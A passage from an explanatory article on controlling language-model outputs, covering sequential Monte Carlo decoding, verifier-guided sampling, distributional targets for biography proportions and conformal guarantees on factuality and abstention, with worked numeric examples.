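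Timing also seems to matter. Without the additional check, resampling raised the score for planning goals from 0.08 to 0.40, nearly as high as the full method. So the weights did contain useful information about this task, but it helped only when the program used it before the texts were finished. For molecules, resampling without the additional check did not improve the score. Which part of the method is worth the extra computation therefore depends on the task.

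#### The comparison with larger models

Loula and colleagues report that their method lets small models beat models more than eight times larger. They repeated the tests with smaller Llama models, which had 8 billion parameters for Python and 1 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | Smaller model, full method | Larger model, mask only | Larger model, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
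| Python | 0.29 | 0.21 (no mask) | 0.41 |
| SQL | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Molecules | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The smaller model with the additional checks beat the larger model without them on three of the four tasks, though the margins of error overlap for planning goals. When the larger model also had the checks, it did better than the smaller one on every task. These results suggest that a good check can improve results more than a larger model can, at least where a program can recognize mistakes early.

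For the Python result, the check ran each program on the task's own test cases, which were also used to score it. The check looked only for crashes, not for wrong answers, but a programmer without test cases would gain less.

#### Better approximation and better results

These gains could have come from having more checks rather than from getting closer to the target distribution. Loula and colleagues therefore estimated how far each method's outputs were from the target, using one typical problem per task. Without the weight correction, sampling with the mask and the additional check produced outputs significantly further from the target on all four tasks. Resampling brought the outputs closer for Python and planning goals but made no significant difference for SQL and molecules.

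The researchers also grouped outputs with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group, and compared these totals with the scores. With the full method, the correlation between the two was 0.79 for planning goals, 0.83 for molecules, 0.81 for SQL and 0.37 for Python. Answers with more weight therefore tended to be better, so the weights give a rough measure of confidence as well as a way to choose an output.

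The evidence supports the theory but doesn't settle it, because there was only one problem per task. The additional checks also provide new information about which answers work, so they would probably improve results even if the weights followed a different formula.

#### What the extra texts cost

The additional checks averaged 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules, 7 for Python, 11 for planning goals and 31 for SQL. At the SQL rate, a 100-token query takes about three extra seconds. The researchers call the overhead minimal, but they compare the method with an ordinary mask and count only the checks and the resampling. Using ten particles also requires the model to generate ten texts. A GPU can process them together, so this takes much less than ten times as long, but it still uses more computation and memory.

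Resampling uses the extra texts efficiently. For Python and molecules, the full method with 5 particles did at least as well as the version without resampling did with 50. For SQL, the two did almost equally well.

### Checking a few tokens instead of 100,000

A mask must specify whether each token in the vocabulary is allowed. That is feasible for a grammar, because software can rule out thousands of tokens at once, but not for a constraint that requires running a separate program on each candidate. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these checks by drawing a token from the model's own probabilities and checking only that one. If the constraint forbids it, the decoder removes it from the candidates and draws again.

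Suppose the tokens after "mortg" are "age" with probability 95%, "ages" with 4% and a full stop with 1%, and only the full stop obeys the rule. Ordinary rejection sampling can draw "age" repeatedly and would need 100 draws on average. Removing each token once it is rejected reduces the average to about 2.8. The chosen token still follows exactly the distribution that a full mask would give, and the decoder never checks more tokens than it would to build that mask.

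Sequential Monte Carlo also needs Z for the weights, and a decoder that has checked only three tokens can't add up the probabilities of all the allowed ones. Lipkin and colleagues therefore continue drawing until they get another allowed token, which may be the same one, and estimate Z from the rejections:

estimated Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. If the decoder rejects "age" and "ages", accepts the full stop and then draws the full stop again, the estimate is (1 − 0.99) / 3 = 0.0033. The true value is 0.01. Other sequences of draws give estimates of up to 1, but the average over all sequences, weighted by their probability, is exactly 0.01. Sequential Monte Carlo needs only estimates that are right on average, so the errors make the weights noisier without biasing the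 method towards particular texts.

The method's running time depends on how well the model already follows the constraint. If 99% of the model's probability is on allowed tokens, the first draw nearly always succeeds. The method therefore runs faster with better models, whereas a mask takes the same time with any model. Lipkin and colleagues report gains in both speed and accuracy over the leading alternatives on five kinds of task, including generating SQL, molecules and JSON.

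### Looking ahead for tone and topic

Neither a token mask nor a quick check of the next token can determine whether a text will turn out polite. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) addresses constraints of this kind, such as those on toxicity, sentiment and topic. It uses a verifier, a neural network that reads a whole text and estimates the probability that the text has the desired quality. This estimate serves as a graded score.

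Their method multiplies each next token's probability by the chance that a text continuing with that token will satisfy the verifier. In the five-letter example, that gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B. B therefore gets its correct 91% at the first step, with a single text and no resampling. But finding these chances requires looking at an enormous number of possible continuations.

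Ahmed and colleagues estimate them. For each of the most likely next tokens, a smaller model quickly drafts the rest of the text, and the verifier scores the draft. They then use the verifier's gradient, which describes how the score would change if the words changed slightly, to estimate the average score of many similar continuations without generating them. They report that the resulting texts met the constraint with a probability above 95% and were no less fluent, as measured by how predictable the text was.

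They chose this approach partly because sequential Monte Carlo can need a very large number of particles. After several rounds of resampling, most of the surviving texts may also descend from the same one or two, as in the example where nearly all ten became copies of B. But the gradient in their approximation is a good guide only for texts similar to the draft, so the estimate could be poor when the eventual text is very different.

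The two 2025 methods suit different constraints. Lipkin and colleagues' method is the natural choice when a program can definitively check whether an unfinished text is acceptable, and it reproduces the mask's probabilities exactly. Ahmed and colleagues' method is approximate, but it can handle qualities that appear only in the whole text.

### An English tutor on a small model

A beginner learning English may need practice with "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing, so a tutor should use that pattern in conversation. Leading models usually do this when asked, but small models that could run on a learner's own device often don't. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested whether sequential Monte Carlo could make small models as reliable as leading ones at this task.

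Each grammar pattern has two checks. A quick check runs on the unfinished text and reduces a penalty when it finds a promising word such as "enjoy". A stricter check analyses the finished sentence and accepts "enjoy swimming" but not "enjoy something".

Qwen 2 0.5B used the requested pattern 58% of the time with a detailed prompt and one particle, and 98% of the time with eight particles. An earlier study, which used a different grader, reported 96.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times larger that also had an extra validation step. When McCurdy and colleagues graded the larger model's replies with their own system, it scored 85.8%, so the small model's lead may be larger than it appears from the reported figures. In a small sample of the small model's replies, human judges found the pattern in 35% of those generated with one particle and 98.5% of those generated with 16.

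With the same strict check, rejection sampling reached 82.4% with eight complete replies and 91.2% with 32. Guiding the text as it develops therefore did better with a quarter as many replies. The comparison is slightly unfair to rejection sampling, because a run counted as a failure if no reply passed the strict check, even if the grader would have accepted one.

Additional constraints require more particles. When the researchers also limited the model to about 3,400 words that a beginner would know, its success rate with four particles fell from 95% to 85%. Eight particles brought it back to 94%.

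The computing requirements were acceptable for a model of this size. With 32 particles on an ordinary processor, it used about 5 GiB of memory, compared with 2.3 GiB for one particle. Llama 3.1 8B needed 39 GiB of graphics memory with 16 particles, far more than most personal devices have, and 16 GiB with one. At 32 particles it wrote only 60 words a minute, slower than learners typically read.

### Good scores and bad outputs

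All of these methods favour texts with high scores, including texts that the score wrongly rates highly. The tutor's checks only test whether a pattern is present, not whether the English is good. In a harder experiment, where each reply had to include three patterns, a model wrote "I never thought he would get caught, didn't he?" The question tag doesn't fit the sentence, and a learner who copied it would learn a mistake.

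In that experiment, increasing the number of particles from 1 to 32 raised Llama 3.1 8B's average success rate from 49% to 78%, but its average rating for appropriateness fell from 4.12 to 3.94 out of 5. People who rated a small sample saw no improvement in quality either. The extra computation helped the replies meet the checks, which measured only part of what a teacher would want.

Writing good checks is also difficult. McCurdy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them for all 1,222 patterns in a standard list, ran a script to correct common coding errors, and still had to exclude four. In the experiment with several patterns per reply, they rewrote the checks for 8 of the 29 patterns by hand because results were consistently poor. The finished checks are short programs that a teacher can read and correct, which is an advantage over a neural verifier.

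A small error rate in a verifier can have a large effect when suitable texts are rare. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are suitable, and the verifier passes 95% of the suitable ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, it passes 95 suitable and 45 unsuitable ones, so only 68% of the texts that satisfy the verifier are suitable.

The model's own probabilities, the other half of the formula, can also be wrong. Training often leaves nearly all the probability on one option, as with GPT-4o's random draws. If a model gives a curt reply a probability of 99.9% and a friendly one 0.1%, scoring the friendly reply twice as high raises its probability only to about 0.2%. A hard constraint would rule out the curt reply, but the program would still have to find the friendly one, which has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten complete drafts.

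## Constraints on many outputs: target proportions and guaranteed error rates

Checking texts one at a time cannot enforce a rule such as "half of the biographies should be about women". A biography of a woman could come from a model that writes about women 7% of the time or from one that always does. Telling the two models apart requires counting over many biographies.

Rewarding each biography of a woman doesn't work either, because the model would earn the highest reward by writing only about women. The reward has to depend on the proportion of biographies that are about women.

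### The closest distribution that meets the target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat the target as a condition on the model's whole output distribution. Many distributions meet it, including one that gives the same biography of Marie Curie half the time. The researchers look for the one closest to the original model's, because the original model already writes fluent and varied text. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The closest distribution is:

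p(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

Here a(x) is the original probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The target determines the number λ, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same weight, exp(λ). If 10% of the original biographies are about women, that weight has to be 9:

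| Biographies | Share before | Weight | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Others | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 50% |

Any two biographies of women keep their relative probabilities, as do any two other biographies. The formula has the same form as the one for soft constraints on a single text, except that the target determines the size of the scores instead of the developer choosing it. For several targets, the researchers draw 20,000 texts from the original model and adjust the weights until the weighted proportions are close to the targets.

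The weights describe the right distribution but don't produce text. Rejection sampling could generate text by keeping every biography of a woman and one in nine of the others, but it would need an average of five drafts for each one kept. Khalifa and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to approximate the new distribution. The copy learns from sampled texts, and at first each biography of a woman counts nine times as much as a biography of anyone else. When the copy gets closer to the target, it replaces the original model as the source of samples. Once 30% of the samples are about women, each of those needs to count only 2.3 times as much as each of the others.

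### The biography experiment

The researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Judging by the pronouns, only 7.4% of the biographies it then generated were about women, compared with 18.6% on the English Wikipedia. Four of the six experiments in the table combine a 50% target for women with a requirement that every biography be about one type of profession.

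| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
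| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every proportion moved towards its target, but most stopped well short. (The paper's main text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7% for the first experiment.) Part of the gap may come from the weights, which the researchers stopped adjusting when the squared error fell below 0.01. That threshold allows a single target to be off by 10 percentage points. Rare features were the hardest to bring to their targets. In the last experiment, a quarter of the biographies were still not about scientists, although a simple filter could have ensured that all of them were.

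The evidence on fluency and diversity comes mainly from 17 other tests that constrain each output individually, for example by requiring the word "Paris". Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Their method stayed closest to the original model and produced the most varied text overall, but it met the constraints slightly less often than the strongest alternative, which rewards a model for meeting the constraint and penalizes it for drifting from the original. On a task requiring very positive text, two sentences made up 80% of that alternative's 10,000 samples. So the new method seems to lose less variety than ordinary rewards do, at least on a small and now very old model.

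A correct overall proportion can also hide large imbalances. Suppose 30% of a model's biographies are about artists, of whom 20% are women, and the rest are about athletes, of whom 2% are women. Women are then 7.4% of the total, so reaching a 50% target requires giving their biographies a weight of 12.5. This makes 76% of the artists women but only 20% of the athletes. It also raises the share of artists from 30% to 53%, although the target was only for the proportion of women.

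A developer who wants balance within each occupation has to set a target for each one. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models towards such targets and measures the error over 100 runs. Over that many runs, even a perfect sampler would miss a 50% target by about 4 percentage points on average.

### Training models to follow stated proportions

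Khalifa and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of targets, but some recent work tries to teach a model to follow whatever proportions the prompt gives. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes 12 models on artificial requests for random numbers. One version of the training uses many numbers drawn from the target distribution. The other uses the correct probability of each token, calculated from that distribution. Suppose a model should answer 7 half the time, 12 with probability 30% and 15 with probability 20%, and writes one digit per token. Its first token should be "7" or "1" with equal probability, and after "1" it should write "2" 60% of the time and "5" 40% of the time. Both versions substantially improved sampling from kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, and the improvement extended to requests in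 ordinary language.

Reinforcement learning must be modified to do the same. A common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to one prompt and rewards each by how far its score exceeds the group's average. Suppose a model should simulate a fair coin, and its eight responses are six heads and two tails. A score for the group's proportions is the same for all eight responses, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each, and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead give each response a signal based on how over- or under-represented its outcome is, so that heads become less likely and tails more likely. They report much smaller errors on target distributions that weren't in the training data, with little loss of general ability.

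*MaD-RL* (2026) combines a reward for matching target proportions with a reward for doing the task well. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model ended up producing answers in a single category, which differed between two training runs. A bonus for variety can spread answers across categories but doesn't control their proportions. The researchers tested their method on the mix of human languages in mathematical reasoning and the mix of programming languages in code.

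If the feature is easy to request, a developer can avoid this training by using a random number generator to choose "woman" or "man" before each prompt.

### A limit on errors from 99 examples

An error limit such as "at most 10% of answers may contain a false claim" is also a condition on many outputs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over decades, can enforce such a limit. It needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

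Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to remove doubtful claims from an answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a reliability score. Here is an invented answer about a painter, with scores from 0 to 5:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She painted landscapes. | 5 | Yes |
| She was born in Lyon. | 4 | Yes |
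| She was born in 1871. | 3 | No |
| She taught in Paris. | 2 | Yes |

To get rid of the false claim using the scores alone, a program has to remove every claim that scores 3 or less, including the true one about Paris. This answer's cutoff is therefore 3. With 99 calibration questions and a tolerated error of 10%, the procedure is:

1. People check the claims in all 99 answers, and a program finds the cutoff for each answer.
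2. The program sorts the 99 cutoffs and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
3. In every new answer, it removes all claims that score at or below the threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

The guarantee comes from ranking the questions' cutoffs. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its cutoff is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100. In 90 of those 100 positions, the new cutoff is no higher than the threshold, so the program removes every false claim. Ties can only make this more likely.

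For n examples and a tolerated error α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α is 0.1, 50 examples give a rank of 46, meaning the 46th smallest value. Eight examples give a rank of 9, but there are only eight values, so the program would have to remove everything.

This argument doesn't require the scores to be well calibrated, or even sensible. Random scores would meet the limit too, but the program would have to remove many more true claims. This makes the method useful for overconfident models, as long as their scores tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones.

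Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Their best practical score counted how many of five additional answers supported each claim. Before filtering, 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, the share rose from 78% to 93% with about a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose from 75% to about 90% with about 10% of the steps removed.

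In one of these problems, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It gave i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i, so it got 3i instead of i. The filter removed the wrong step and left i + i⁻²⁵ + i for the reader to finish.

### Answers with nothing left in them

For one athlete, the filter removed everything, and the final text just recommended a search engine. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters when a model also gets reference texts. Suppose 60 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim. The method meets its 10% limit, but a quarter of the answers that contain any information are partly wrong.

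Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers still contain a claim, how often those answers are free of errors, and whether enough information remains to answer the question. On three datasets, they found that strict limits often left too little to be useful. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

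### Deciding when to abstain

A system can also give or withhold a whole answer. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take a model's greedy answer, sample ten more at temperature 0.9, and have the model judge how many of them agree with it. The system abstains if too few do. It uses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

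Here w is the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, it can get at most nine wrong. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Agreeing samples required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (w + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 30 | 31% |
| 5 | 75 | 16 | 17% |
| 8 | 55 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 35 | 4 | 5% |

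The system would require eight agreeing samples before answering. It would then answer 55 questions and get nine of them wrong, an error rate of 16%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. A user who sees only the answers might reasonably expect the guarantee to limit the share of those answers that are wrong.

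The researchers tested Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have been somewhere. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Questions | Limit | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9% |
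| | 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| | 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |

All four results are within the limit. On Temporal Sequences, a score based on the answer's token probabilities gave similar error rates but made the system abstain far more often, at rates of 21.9% and 61.4%. On TriviaQA, however, the stricter limit made the system abstain on two-thirds of the questions without making the remaining answers any more reliable. A simpler version that counted agreeing samples in whole numbers had to abstain on every question at the 10% limit, because even answers backed by all ten samples were wrong too often.

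The formula also determines how many examples the method needs. With 15 examples and a limit of 5%, the formula gives 1/16, or 6.25%, even if there are no errors, so the system has to abstain on everything. In the experiments, it abstained on everything with 10 and 15 examples and began to answer with 20.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the answers are graded. On Temporal Sequences, a model judged whether answers were right, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 points higher than measured. They calibrated the grader's threshold separately. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set both thresholds from the same calibration set.

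### An average over similar questions

The limit applies to an average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of a service's questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the system gives wrong answers to 4% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones. The average is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit, although anyone with a hard question will probably get a wrong answer. In general, no method can guarantee the error rate for each individual input without further assumptions, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

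The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one. With 99 examples, the real success rate for a particular threshold is typically within about 3 points of 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, the success rate varied by about 9 points, though some of that came from having only 25 questions to test on.

Some stricter methods guarantee the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but they can require much more data. With a 10% limit on Temporal Sequences, one of them abstained on 98.7% of questions after calibration on 900 examples and on 28.7% after 3,200. The ordinary method abstained on about 12% in both cases.

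### When the questions or the settings change

If half of the questions in the example become hard, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 64% = 34%, with the same model and threshold. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee fails in practice when the calibration data differ from the questions people ask, and when misleading material appears among the reference texts.

The guarantee can fail when the model's settings change, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed the temperature or the number format between calibration and use. They tested eight models on four sets of questions with fixed answer options, in 12 configurations. Tests with unchanged settings could substantially overstate how often the guarantee would hold after a change, by an amount that varied between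 models and datasets.

Pinhanez and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B suggest how this can happen. At temperature 1, the model was consistently wrong on only 7% of the questions, so a developer who calibrated at that temperature could meet a 10% limit on wrong answers by having the model answer only when nine of ten samples agree. At temperature 0.3, the same rule would allow wrong answers to 22% of the questions.

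*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes handling a changing mix of questions by using a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to, such as easy or hard, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. On artificial data, this kept the promised rate in cases where the standard method didn't. On a language task, both methods roughly met the target, but the standard one varied more. The guarantee depends on the classifier, and a kind of question that never appeared during calibration would presumably still cause trouble.

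When the settings change, the remedy is to recalibrate with the ones users will get. The 99 questions can stay the same, but the model has to answer them again, and people have to check any new claims.
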